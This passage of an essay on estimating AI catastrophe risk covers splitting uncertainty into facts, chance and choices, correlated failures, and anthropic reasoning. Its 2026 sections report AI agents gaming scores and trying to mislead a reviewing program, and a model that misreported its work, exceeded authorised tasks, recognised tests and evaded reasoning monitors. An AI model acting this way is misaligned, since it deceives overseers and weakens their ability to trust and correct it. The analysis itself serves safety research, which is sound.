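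Those figures depend heavily on the design of the test. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability under 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Such a contest is feasible, so overestimation of rare events can sometimes be detected. But the contest wouldn't show that skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI.

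Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should reject policies such as restricting AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader replied beneath their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that a restriction would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Better forecasts wouldn't settle whether that is right, because it depends on what governments owe their citizens.

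Officials must decide how to respond to the risk, and their decisions imply betting odds. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss if an AI disaster happened. On average, it is worth buying if the probability of disaster is above 20%. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] allows any probability from 0.1% to 99.7%, so it doesn't settle the choice. Officials who buy the safeguard act as though the probability is above 20%, and those who decline as though it is below, even if they never name a figure.

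Avoiding a definite probability can also lead someone to turn down a certain profit. Suppose a ticket pays $6 if Lohn's die shows a star, and another pays $6 if it doesn't. Someone who pays only what Belief supports would offer at most $1 for the star ticket and $2 for the other. That person would refuse both if they were offered separately at $2 and $3, although together they cost $5 and are certain to pay $6. A defender of Belief can reply that the same person would buy the pair. But officials often have to decide on policies one at a time, and they need a further rule for handling the gap between Belief and Plausibility. One such rule, preparing for the worst plausible case, is a form of ambiguity aversion.

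Once an official has a probability, a Bayesian can tell them whether to buy the safeguard, but Bayes' theorem doesn't determine whether to use the superforecasters' 0.38% or a worried expert's 12%. The answers to Lohn's extra questions would at least show whether either estimate was based on much evidence. If neither was, and there was time, the official might pay for research before deciding about the safeguard.

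## Which parts of an estimate are settled facts and which are chance events

Research that an official might fund could settle some unknowns in an AI estimate but not others. In a detailed enough model, almost any event depends on hidden facts, as Analyst C's relabelling showed, so the practical question is whether anyone could find the answer before it matters.

Some of the unknowns in an estimate of AI catastrophe are facts that researchers could discover, such as how training shapes an AI system's goals, or whether people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Others are chance events that nobody can predict well, such as an accident, a political shock or one company pulling ahead of its rivals.

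Choices by developers and governments are neither settled facts nor chance events. An outside forecaster has to guess at them, much as with chance events, but the people making the choices can settle them. A minister considering a ban on some kind of AI development gains little from an estimate that assumes a 30% chance of the ban. She needs one estimate with the ban and another without it.

### Sorting the six steps

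This section sorts Carlsmith's six steps into facts, events and choices, which he does not do himself. The sorting is an interpretation of the considerations he discusses, with some examples added.

| Step | Facts open to discovery | Contingent events | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful planning systems become possible and affordable | What methods and how much computing power they need | Wars, recessions, lucky breakthroughs | How much to invest |
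| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | Whether planning makes systems more useful, or emerges anyway as they improve | Which products succeed first | Liability laws, subsidies |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | How training shapes goals; whether oversight methods still work on more capable systems | Which ideas researchers come across in time | How much to spend on safety research |
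| 4. Deployed systems do great damage by seeking power | Whether tests can detect deception | Accidents; who leads; what situations the systems meet | Whether to deploy a doubtful system |
| 5. They disempower humanity | How fast capabilities can grow | Whether a smaller disaster comes first; political shocks | How governments respond |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | What the systems would do with power | Which systems end up in control | Few at this stage |

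Step 1 depends mostly on settled facts, such as whether a certain amount of computing power is enough to run such systems. But because it has a 2070 deadline, it also depends on chance events that could delay them, such as a war that destroys chip factories.

Step 2 depends mainly on how useful it is for a system to plan and to understand power. If these abilities make a system more valuable, or are a by-product of other improvements, developers will find them hard to avoid. Developers are learning how useful the abilities are by building such systems, though a government could still change the incentives.

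Most of what alignment research could discover is relevant to step 3. Carlsmith divides the problem into controlling a system's objectives, its capabilities and the circumstances it meets, and experiments can address all three. However, "much harder" is a comparison between methods that researchers may not have invented yet, so some of the uncertainty in his 40% comes from luck and funding.

Step 4 depends more on people's decisions. A flawed system might do no harm if its developer keeps it in the laboratory, but it might do a great deal if the developer releases it in response to a competitor's progress. This step is connected to step 3 because a deceptive system could hide its flaws from the people deciding whether to deploy it.

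Luck probably matters most in step 5. A failure that costs billions might alarm governments in time to prevent a far worse one, but nobody can know beforehand whether the smaller failure will come first. Governments choose how to respond to it, and how fast AI improves in the meantime is partly a technical fact.

Step 6 raises a question of values that doesn't belong in any column. Researchers might learn what AI systems would do with the power they took, but no experiment can show whether the result would count as the destruction of humanity's potential. Carlsmith doesn't assume it is always good for humans to keep power.

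Treating each step as entirely fact or entirely chance is crude, but it gives a sense of scale. Suppose steps 1, 2, 3 and 6 are settled facts, while steps 4 and 5 are chance. The credence that all four facts hold is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 0.20. If they do, the chance of catastrophe is 0.65 × 0.40, or 26%. The epistemic share is about 22%, compared with 8% when only step 3 was treated as a fact. Even answering all four factual questions would leave most of the expected forecasting error.

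### How chance turns into fact

Before developers train a model, whether it will be misaligned is partly a matter of chance, because random choices during training can affect the result. After training, whether it is misaligned is a settled fact, even if nobody knows the answer yet.

Suppose a training method produces a misaligned model 30% of the time. Before training, someone who knows this rate should have a 30% credence that the model will be misaligned. After training, their credence should stay at 30% if they learn nothing more, as with the covered coin, but they can now test the model. If a test flags 80% of misaligned models and 10% of aligned ones, a flag raises the credence to 77% and a pass lowers it to 9%.

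Those figures assume that the test works as well on this model as on others. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to avoid being cleaned up, whereas a power-seeking AI system would work against the people trying to stop it. If misaligned models can recognise the test and only 20% of them fail it, a pass lowers the credence that the model is misaligned from 30% to 28%. Whether the model is aligned is a settled fact in both cases, but a test that misaligned models can recognise provides very little evidence about it. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that its audits before release had not shown how severe the misalignment in its models already was.

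Choices and events become facts once they happen. Forecasters can then look up whether a legislature passed a law or which developer took the lead, so readers also need to know the date of an estimate. In 2021, Carlsmith's 40% for step 3 was partly about models that nobody had trained yet. By 2026, developers had trained some of those models, and researchers could run experiments on them.

### How three sets of authors divide the uncertainty

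Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a range of how difficult making AI safe could be, from very easy to impossible, and divides it into three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and catastrophe from a safety failure is very unlikely. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than humans, so people must not build one.

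The company presents the pessimistic possibility as "simply an empirical fact" about AI, which would make it discoverable. It gives no credences for the scenarios and no chance of catastrophe within each, so nobody can calculate an overall probability of catastrophe. Choices appear to matter most in the intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, where the outcome depends on how much effort developers make or whether they stop.

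Anthropic also warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, which scenario is true may already be settled but hard to discover in time.

Anthropic's later statements haven't narrowed the range much. In 2026 the company still described this work as "unsettled science". Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher there, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that there are still strong reasons to put substantial probability on worlds where alignment is hard. He thinks systems less capable than humans are much easier to oversee than more capable ones.

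Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more certain about the facts. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) with anything like present methods. They think this outcome is predictable even though nobody can predict how it will come about, and they call for an international halt to development.

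Their claim leaves open whether anyone will build superintelligence, so an overall estimate based on the book would presumably have most of its uncertainty in human choices. Someone who fully accepted the claim, saw no other route to catastrophe, and gave a 20% probability to anyone building superintelligence this way would put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, like Analysts A, B and C, but with all of the uncertainty being about what people will do.

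Yudkowsky and Soares argue that safety methods will face their first real test on a system able to take over, when it is too late to correct a failure. Some critics reply that problems would appear in weaker systems first, giving developers many chances to learn. The two sides disagree about how much people can discover in time, as well as about how hard alignment is.

In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano split his estimate by type of outcome. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces his numbers, which concern humanity irreversibly ruining its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He does not say which uncertainties are about facts, events or choices, so the last column is an inference.

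| Outcome | Probability | Main uncertainty (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% | Facts about training, and how much effort developers make |
| Those systems don't, but the smarter AI they build does | 7% | The same, for systems nobody has designed yet |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% | Events and choices |
| Humanity ruins its future in another way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% | Mostly choices |
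| Total | 46% | |

AI takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 points. The other 24 would remain even if researchers proved that takeover was impossible, unless the proof changed how people behaved.

Even the takeover figure depends heavily on choices. Christiano has said that his 15% estimate for systems built by humans would be about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid takeover, though he doubts that "no effort" is a fully coherent scenario. He has also said that he has very little idea how real the problem is. His examples of what he doesn't know include discoverable facts, such as whether AI systems will learn to deceive their trainers and whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly will also be honest about hard ones.

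Yudkowsky and Soares could agree with Christiano about what governments are likely to do and still give a much higher probability of catastrophe, because they treat as settled a question he considers open.

### Asking for the split

Forecasters could show how much of their estimate depends on alignment difficulty by answering a few more questions.

1. Fix the outcome, the date, and what developers and governments will do.
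2. Define easy, moderate and hard alignment. Adapting Anthropic's scenarios, it is easy if existing techniques are nearly sufficient, moderate if a large research effort would succeed in time, and hard if even that would fail.
3. Ask for the probability of catastrophe in each case.
4. Ask for the credence in each case.
5. Multiply each probability by its credence, add the results, and compare the total with the forecaster's original estimate.

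The three analysts could answer as follows. C's easier world is now split into an easy case and a moderate case, which together still average 5%.

| Analyst | Risk if easy | Risk if moderate | Risk if hard | Credences, in that order | Overall | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% | Any | 20% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 20% | 100% |
| C | 1% | 11% | 65% | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 20% | 43% |

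Splitting the easier world raises C's epistemic share only from 42% to 43%, because most of the spread comes from the hard world. Three categories are probably enough for C, and adding more would make the questions harder to answer.

The definitions must not refer to the outcome. If "hard" means that alignment fails and disaster follows, the risk in that case is 100% by definition and the answer is useless. The questions must also make clear what people will do in each case. Hard alignment might cause early failures that frighten governments into acting, and one forecaster's "risk if hard" could include that response while another's leaves it out. Christiano's 15% and 50% suggest asking the questions at least twice, once for the effort a forecaster expects and once for a specified policy.

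Touzet and colleagues recommend structured elicitation with calibration, and a model that represents the dependencies between events. Asking forecasters about difficulty first is a simple way to account for the shared cause that Bates's sampling left out, because a forecaster who considers one level of difficulty at a time can raise the probabilities of several of Carlsmith's steps together.

The answers will still be rough. Christiano says he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, and that readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. A forecaster who varies that much should answer on several days before anyone draws conclusions from a gap of a few percentage points between two cases.

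Alignment difficulty is not one fixed number, because it depends on the methods developers use, the effort they make, and what counts as success. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith calls the standard for success hazy and rejects one demanding version, which is learning to build systems that people would happily give almost unlimited power. Avoiding a hostile takeover is a lower standard, and presumably an easier one to meet. How much effort it would take to make a particular kind of AI meet a particular standard is still an unknown fact, separate from the developers' choice of how much effort to make. The effort required would change if developers switched to another kind of AI.

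### What two findings from 2026 say about difficulty

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). They did the work in an Anthropic fellowship programme.

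For each failure, five agents running on the model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. It could not see the test questions or copy behaviour from a stronger model. In Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. All ten improved results on a benchmark the agents had never worked on, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

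Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods. Their proposals covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from luck. On deception, Anthropic compares the 85% of the gap closed by the agents with the 20% closed by the humans, but the human figure is an average over six proposals. The agents' best method did only about 20% better than the best of those six.

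One would expect this kind of success if alignment were easy, but it is also compatible with alignment being hard. The trained models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues chose them because they had plenty of room to improve. Researchers already knew how to measure each of the failures. Hubinger would expect people to manage systems like these even if alignment were hard, since such systems are less capable than the people overseeing them.

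Another of their experiments is more relevant to the hard case. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours developing training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index of AI capabilities. Sonnet 5 was also working to improve results on the same kind of audit that produced the 65% figure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains in their study would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

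Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent re-ran the same model hoping to get a better score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the program reviewing its proposals. None of these attempts became a reported method. They warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

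The other finding points towards greater difficulty. In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks instead of giving up early, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its limits. Both articles rely on a *Wall Street Journal* report, so they don't confirm each other.

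The trade-off resembles Carlsmith's step 3, in which the attractive system is easier to build than the safe one. But the model's behaviour was a fact that testing could discover, and OpenAI's tests found the problem. The company then chose to hold the model back, which a company under more commercial pressure might not have done. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline.

OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's report that the new model performed about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the earlier public model. That suggests the problems with GPT-6.1 were fixable. However, the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Equal scores are weaker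 evidence of equal alignment if the newer model recognises tests more often. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow, so he reads similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground.

Analyst C can calculate how each reading would change the 20% estimate, using the original hard and easier worlds. If C thinks Chen and colleagues' results were twice as likely in the easier world, C's credence in the hard world falls from 25% to 14%, and the overall risk falls to about 14%. If C thinks OpenAI's test results were twice as likely in the hard world, then on that evidence alone the credence rises to 40% and the risk to 29%. If C accepts both readings and treats the results as independent, the two updates cancel and the estimate stays at 20%. If C believes the hard world would produce the same early successes as the easier one, Chen and colleagues' results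 should not change the estimate.

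## Whether risk accumulates over repeated attempts and years

Analysts A, B and C each estimate a 20% probability for a single event. But developers will build many powerful AI systems and run each for months or years, so forecasters often need to turn a risk per system or per year into a total. How the total grows depends on why each analyst gave 20%.

An AI researcher once argued that if running a certain system for one month had a 5% chance of destroying the world, running it for five years would almost certainly destroy it. The chance of surviving 60 such months is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of disaster is about 95%. He later noticed that this calculation might not fit his beliefs. His 5% could be his credence that the system is lethal as soon as anyone runs it, with the other 95% being his credence that it is harmless. The total risk would then be 5% however long the system ran,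 and anyone still alive after the first day would know it was safe.

He concluded that risk from chance accumulates over time, while risk from ignorance doesn't. Readers of his post corrected both claims. Suppose a system's values come out misaligned 5% of the time, and nothing changes them after somebody switches it on. This risk comes from chance, but the chance event happens only once, so the risk is still 5% after ten years.

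Risk can also accumulate when the uncertainty comes from ignorance. A well-intentioned system might still give a disastrous answer to 1% of the questions people could ask, and nobody knows which ones. Each question adds a new unknown, so asking 100 unrelated questions carries a 63% risk of at least one disaster. Multiplying the chances of avoiding disaster is valid whenever the months or questions are independent, meaning that knowing one outcome doesn't help predict the next.

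### Attempts that share an unknown chance

Most real cases lie between attempts that are completely independent and attempts whose outcomes all depend on a single hidden fact. Suppose that several attempts each have the same unknown chance p of failing, and that they would be independent if p were known. An attempt could be a new AI system or one of several safeguards on a system.

Let Y₁ equal 1 if the first attempt fails and 0 if it doesn't, and define Y₂ in the same way for the second. Each has a mean of m and a variance of m(1 − m). As in the two-valve example from Drouin and colleagues, the probability that both fail is E(p²). The covariance is therefore

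Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E(p²) − m² = Var(p)

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between any two attempts:

correlation = Var(p) / (m(1 − m)) = epistemic share

The correlation between attempts is 0 under A, 1 under B and 0.42 under C. If one attempt fails, the chance that the next also fails is 20% under A, 100% under B and 54% (0.1075 / 0.20) under C.

The epistemic share equals the correlation between attempts only when the attempts share the same ignorance. If C relabelled all the remaining chance as hidden facts separate for each attempt, the epistemic share would rise to 100%, but the correlation would stay at 0.42. A forecaster extending an estimate to more attempts should therefore count only the ignorance that carries over from one attempt to the next.

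### Five attempts

With five attempts, the analysts no longer agree.

| Analyst | At least one of 5 fails | All 5 fail | At least one of 20 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 0.03% | 99% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 42% | 2.9% | 73% |

All three expect one failure in five attempts on average. A expects the failures to be scattered, while B expects them to come all together or not at all. Clustering makes it more likely that no attempt in a run fails, and also that every attempt fails.

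Five generations of AI, each able to cause a catastrophe, form what engineers call a series system, which fails if any one part fails. Shared ignorance lowers the risk of such a system, so someone with C's beliefs who multiplied as A does would overstate the risk. Five safeguards of the same type are in parallel, like the two valves. Shared ignorance raises the risk of a parallel system, and C's figure for the five safeguards is about 90 times A's.

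Both results follow because the average of a power is at least as large as the power of the average. So the chance that all n attempts fail, E(pⁿ), is at least mⁿ, and the chance that all n succeed, E((1 − p)ⁿ), is at least (1 − m)ⁿ.

C's total keeps rising with more attempts because even the easier world has a 5% chance of failure each time, while B's total never rises because B's safe world has no risk. Shared ignorance therefore permanently limits the total only if some credence goes to a world with no risk.

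Language models show the same clustering when they repeatedly attempt mathematics problems. If a model solves a problem with probability s on each try, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − s)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines the Pythia family of models on 128 problems. The failure rate averaged over the problems fell only as a power law, which is much slower. Most of the failures that remained after many tries came from problems on which the models had very low success rates. Applying the average success rate to every problem would have greatly overestimated how quickly failures disappear.

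### What a safe attempt teaches

C's total for five attempts is lower than A's because C expects to learn from each success. If the first attempt is safe, Bayes' theorem reduces C's credence in the hard world:

0.25 × 0.35 / 0.80 = 0.109

The risk on the next attempt is then 0.109 × 0.65 + 0.891 × 0.05, or 11.6%. B's risk falls to zero, since one success proves that the methods work. A's stays at 20% no matter how many attempts succeed.

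The epistemic share gives the size of the drop directly. After one safe attempt, the risk on the next is

m × (1 − epistemic share)

For C this is 0.20 × 0.578, which is again 11.6%. A second success would lower C's risk to 7.6%, and five successes would lower it to 5.1%, close to the 5% of the easier world. It can't fall below 5% unless C considers a safer world possible.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes a well-known version of this calculation that Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the early 19th century. Someone who initially regards every chance of failure from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and then sees n successes and no failures, should put the chance that the next attempt fails at 1/(n + 2). Five successes lower that chance from 50% to 14%, but it takes 98 to lower it to 1%. A short record can therefore reassure C, who started with most of the credence on a fairly safe world,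 more easily than it can reassure someone who started with no opinion.

### Years instead of attempts

For risks that continue over time, analysts use a hazard rate, which is the chance of failure per unit of time for something that hasn't failed yet. If the hazard rate is a constant k per year, the chance of surviving t years is

S(t) = e^(−kt)

Suppose someone gives credence 0.5 each to hazard rates of 10% and 0.1% a year. The average is 5.05%, but using it for every year would be wrong, because a world with the high rate probably wouldn't last long.

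| Years | Chance of surviving, with one of the two rates | Chance of surviving, at the constant average rate | Expected hazard rate for survivors, with one of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 5.05% |
| 10 | 68% | 60% | 2.8% |
| 30 | 51% | 22% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 45% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

After 30 safe years, credence in the high rate has fallen from 50% to about 5%, so the expected hazard is about 0.6% a year. The actual hazard rate hasn't changed in either world. As Ord puts it, the change is "in the observer, not in the object being observed".

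He also works out the case where the unknown rate is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum. After t years of survival, the expected hazard approaches 1/t, so 50 safe years would bring it to about 2% a year, provided the maximum was well above that. But if people are certain that the rate is above some minimum, the expected hazard eventually levels off near that minimum, as C's risk does at 5%.

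*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* criticises people who take an expert's credence in nuclear war this year and compound it over a century. If the risk is an independent 5% each year, the chance of avoiding war for 100 years is only 0.6%. If the estimate starts at 5% but is revised down as peaceful years pass, the chance is 17%. With more realistic starting figures, the risk of war over the century is 76% if each year is treated as independent and 57% if the estimate is revised.

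METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives AI agents tasks in software and related fields and records how long each task takes a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the results roughly fitted a constant hazard rate for each minute a person would need. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would then succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks, because it would have to get through two such hours in a row. However, measurements of AI agents also show falling hazard rates, although the cause is unclear.

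Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. This curve, the Weibull distribution, has an extra parameter k, which equals 1 if the hazard is constant and is below 1 if the hazard falls. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k was significantly below 1 for every model, and mostly around 0.6. If k is 0.6, an agent that completes half the tasks of a given length completes about 35% of tasks twice as long. For humans k was about 0.37, which raises that figure to 41%.

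The agents may become less likely to make a mistake as they get further into a task. Alternatively, some tasks may be easier per minute than others, so that the attempts still going after an hour are mostly on easy tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025. A single curve for all the tasks can't show which explanation is right. Similarly, a long period without an AI catastrophe can't show whether the world has become safer or was safe all along. Forecasters who want only next year's risk may not need to know which is true, but anyone judging whether safety work has reduced the risk does.

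### Why safe years with AI may teach less

C's estimate falls from 20% to 11.6% on the assumption that attempts in the hard world fail 65% of the time. But a deceptive system might behave well until it was strong enough to take over, and then success with weaker systems would be poor evidence that stronger ones are safe. If the safe attempt involved a weaker system, the chance of failure might have been only 10% in the hard world and 5% in the easier one. C's credence in the hard world would then fall only from 25% to 24%, and the estimated risk from a system able to take over would fall from 20% to 19%.

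The calculation also assumes the attempts are interchangeable, but each generation of AI is more capable than the last and developers may train it differently. If C thinks there is a 30% chance that the next generation will be different enough to justify returning to the original credences about alignment difficulty, the risk after one safe attempt is 0.7 × 11.6% + 0.3 × 20%, or 14%.

If every generation posed an entirely new problem, B's risk over five generations would be 67%, the same as A's, even though all of B's uncertainty is still ignorance. This is the same situation as the earlier case of the unrelated questions, on a larger scale. But researchers carry methods and experience from one generation to the next, so it would also be a mistake to assume that each problem is entirely new.

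The hazard may grow as AI systems become more powerful. Ord shows that a long safe record can still be reassuring if the hazard rises as a fixed power of time, such as its square, and only the scale is uncertain, because the record is evidence that the scale is small. If the hazard rises exponentially, its growth eventually outweighs this evidence, and having survived longer is no longer a reason to expect a longer future. Nobody knows which pattern AI risk would follow, or whether better safety methods would reverse the growth.

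Compounding by the year may also be the wrong model for AI. A commenter on *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* describes AI as a "step risk" rather than a "state risk". A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a certain condition, such as having nuclear weapons. A step risk comes from a transition, such as the arrival of AI systems more capable than people. If most of the danger lies in that transition, safe years beforehand are weak evidence of how it will go, and a forecaster shouldn't extend the same yearly risk indefinitely beyond it.

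### Can survivors learn from having survived?

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the historical record is misleading because nobody could look back on an extinction. The paper mainly concerns natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and volcanic supereruptions, but the argument would also apply to an AI catastrophe that killed everyone.

In their simplest model, a disaster has a chance P of happening during some past period, and humanity has a chance Q of surviving it. For people alive afterwards, the probability that it happened is

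PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 1/11, so survivors will find the disaster in their past only about 9% of the time, although its chance was 50%. Ćirković and colleagues call the ratio of the two figures (5.5) an overconfidence parameter. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so they conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to cause extinction. On this view, C shouldn't lower the 20% after a safe attempt if a failure would have killed C.

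Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that people should consider the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had different evidence. He imagines Jill, a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She learns that many generations of Earthlings have lived without a fatal eruption and rightly infers that such eruptions are rare. Jack, an Earthling, can know all the same facts about Earth's history. He also knows that he is Jack and not Jill, but this gives him no further evidence about volcanoes, so he should draw the same conclusion.

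The figure of 5.5 compares a known chance of eruption with the frequency that survivors would see, whereas a forecaster knows the frequency and wants to estimate the chance. Suppose Jack's record shows two eruptions in 22 periods, a frequency of 1/11. If the chance of an eruption were 1/2 in each period, survivors would typically see about two. But two eruptions in 22 periods are about 5,000 times more probable if the chance is 1/11 than if it is 1/2. The chance of surviving both eruptions is 0.1² in either case, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

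Jack would neglect a base rate if he estimated the chance at 1/2. If eruptions were that frequent and deadly, humanity would survive 22 periods only about once in 500,000 tries, compared with 15% of the time if the chance were 1/11. Jack's existence is therefore strong evidence against 1/2.

Thomas also explains why the comparison with survivorship bias can mislead. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their age is no evidence that the diet is healthy, because the researcher would have found some centenarians anyway. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, their survival would be good evidence. Thomas argues that Jack's survival also counts as evidence, because nothing guaranteed that there would be Earthlings in his generation.

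Thomas's reply depends on a disputed assumption about when people should match their credences to known chances. He thinks they should do so in ordinary situations, even if the outcome affects how many people will exist. Some philosophers start from an imagined position in which people don't yet know who they are, and treat finding out as further evidence. That can change the result, and Thomas expects the point to be controversial. But his explanation of the 5.5 is convincing, because the evidence about eruptions has to include the fact that people survived them. The dispute also matters less for AI catastrophes that leave witnesses, such as the permanent disempowerment in Carlsmith's fifth step.

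If Thomas is right, humanity's long survival is good evidence about natural dangers. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* uses that record to estimate an upper limit on the natural extinction rate. According to Thomas, 200,000 years of survival supports a rate of 1 in 100 million a year about a million times more strongly than a rate of 7 in 100,000. The estimate excludes dangers that people create, since our ancestors didn't face them. The relevant record for AI covers only the few years in which people have run systems at all like the ones that worry C, and none of those systems has yet had a clear opportunity to take over.

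## Whether different developers' systems would fail together

Several companies are building powerful AI systems at the same time, so a forecaster who gives each system a 20% chance of failing must also consider whether they would fail together. They might, because all their methods depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether training on human feedback still works for systems more capable than people. This is the state-of-knowledge correlation from reactor studies, and it is why Analyst C puts the chance that all five attempts fail at 2.9%.

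A shared cause, such as an error in a dataset that every developer bought, could also damage several systems at once. Learning each system's exact chance of failure would remove the dependence that came from ignorance, but a flawed dataset would still harm every system that used it.

Failure can also spread, for example if one company's AI system breaks into another company's computers or sabotages a model it is helping to train.

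Drouin and colleagues warn that accounting for the state-of-knowledge correlation does not account for common-cause failure, or vice versa, so a reactor model should include both. The two can also affect different groups of components. All the pumps of one type in a plant may share an uncertain failure rate, while a common cause might affect only the pumps in one cooling system.

The NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* defines a common-cause event as two or more components failing at about the same time as a direct result of a shared cause. It excludes cases where one component's failure causes another's, because engineers normally model these separately. Components can share a cause through connected equipment, a common location, or people, including those who design, maintain and test them. AI developers mostly work in separate buildings,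 but they hire from the same pool of researchers and use some of the same suppliers.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest model of common-cause failure assumes that a fixed fraction b of each component's failures comes from causes that make every component fail at once, and that the rest are independent. Engineers usually write this fraction as the Greek letter beta.

Suppose five developers each have a failure chance of 0.20, and b is 0.1. The chance of a common-cause failure is then

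c = 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02

Each developer also has a chance s of failing for its own reasons. Its total chance of failure is c + (1 − c)s, so s must be about 0.184 to keep the total at 0.20. The chance that all five fail is

c + (1 − c)s⁵ = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.184⁵ ≈ 2.0%

If the five were independent, as A assumes, it would be 0.03%.

| Fraction of failures with a common cause (b) | All five fail | At least one fails |
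|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 67% |
| 0.01 | 0.23% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

Even a small b accounts for nearly all of the risk that all five developers fail, but it barely changes the risk that at least one does. At b = 0.1, the correlation between any two developers' failures is 0.08, compared with 0.42 for C, yet the chance that all five fail is 2.0%, not far below C's 2.9%. How often pairs of systems fail together therefore isn't enough to determine how often all five would.

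Drouin and colleagues' warning applies to C as well. If a tenth of the failures in both the hard and the easier world have a common cause, C's estimate of the chance that all five developers fail rises from 2.9% to 4.2%. B's stays at 20%, because B already expects the developers to succeed or fail together.

The model leaves out causes that affect only some developers, such as a supplier that three of the five use. Engineers have more detailed models for these cases, and they estimate the fractions from records of past multiple failures. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, so the 0.1 above is only an illustration. The nearest substitute is researchers' measurements of how often today's AI models make the same mistakes.

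### Do models make the same mistakes?

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to expert-level science. Each model answered every question five times. For each pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer, then corrected for the agreement expected by chance. They based this correction on each model's error rate and on how often the other 36 models gave each wrong answer. On the resulting scale, 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is the maximum.

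Tieman and Markou also collected the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts, and used a compression program to measure how similar the patterns in two models' writing were. The pairs with the most similar writing averaged 0.167 on the failure scale. The least similar pairs averaged 0.086, which is about half as much excess agreement but still more than chance would predict. Pairs whose answers differed most in meaning failed together no less than pairs whose answers meant nearly the same thing. The relationship with writing patterns was fairly weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for ability and meaning. They did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group of them more reliable.

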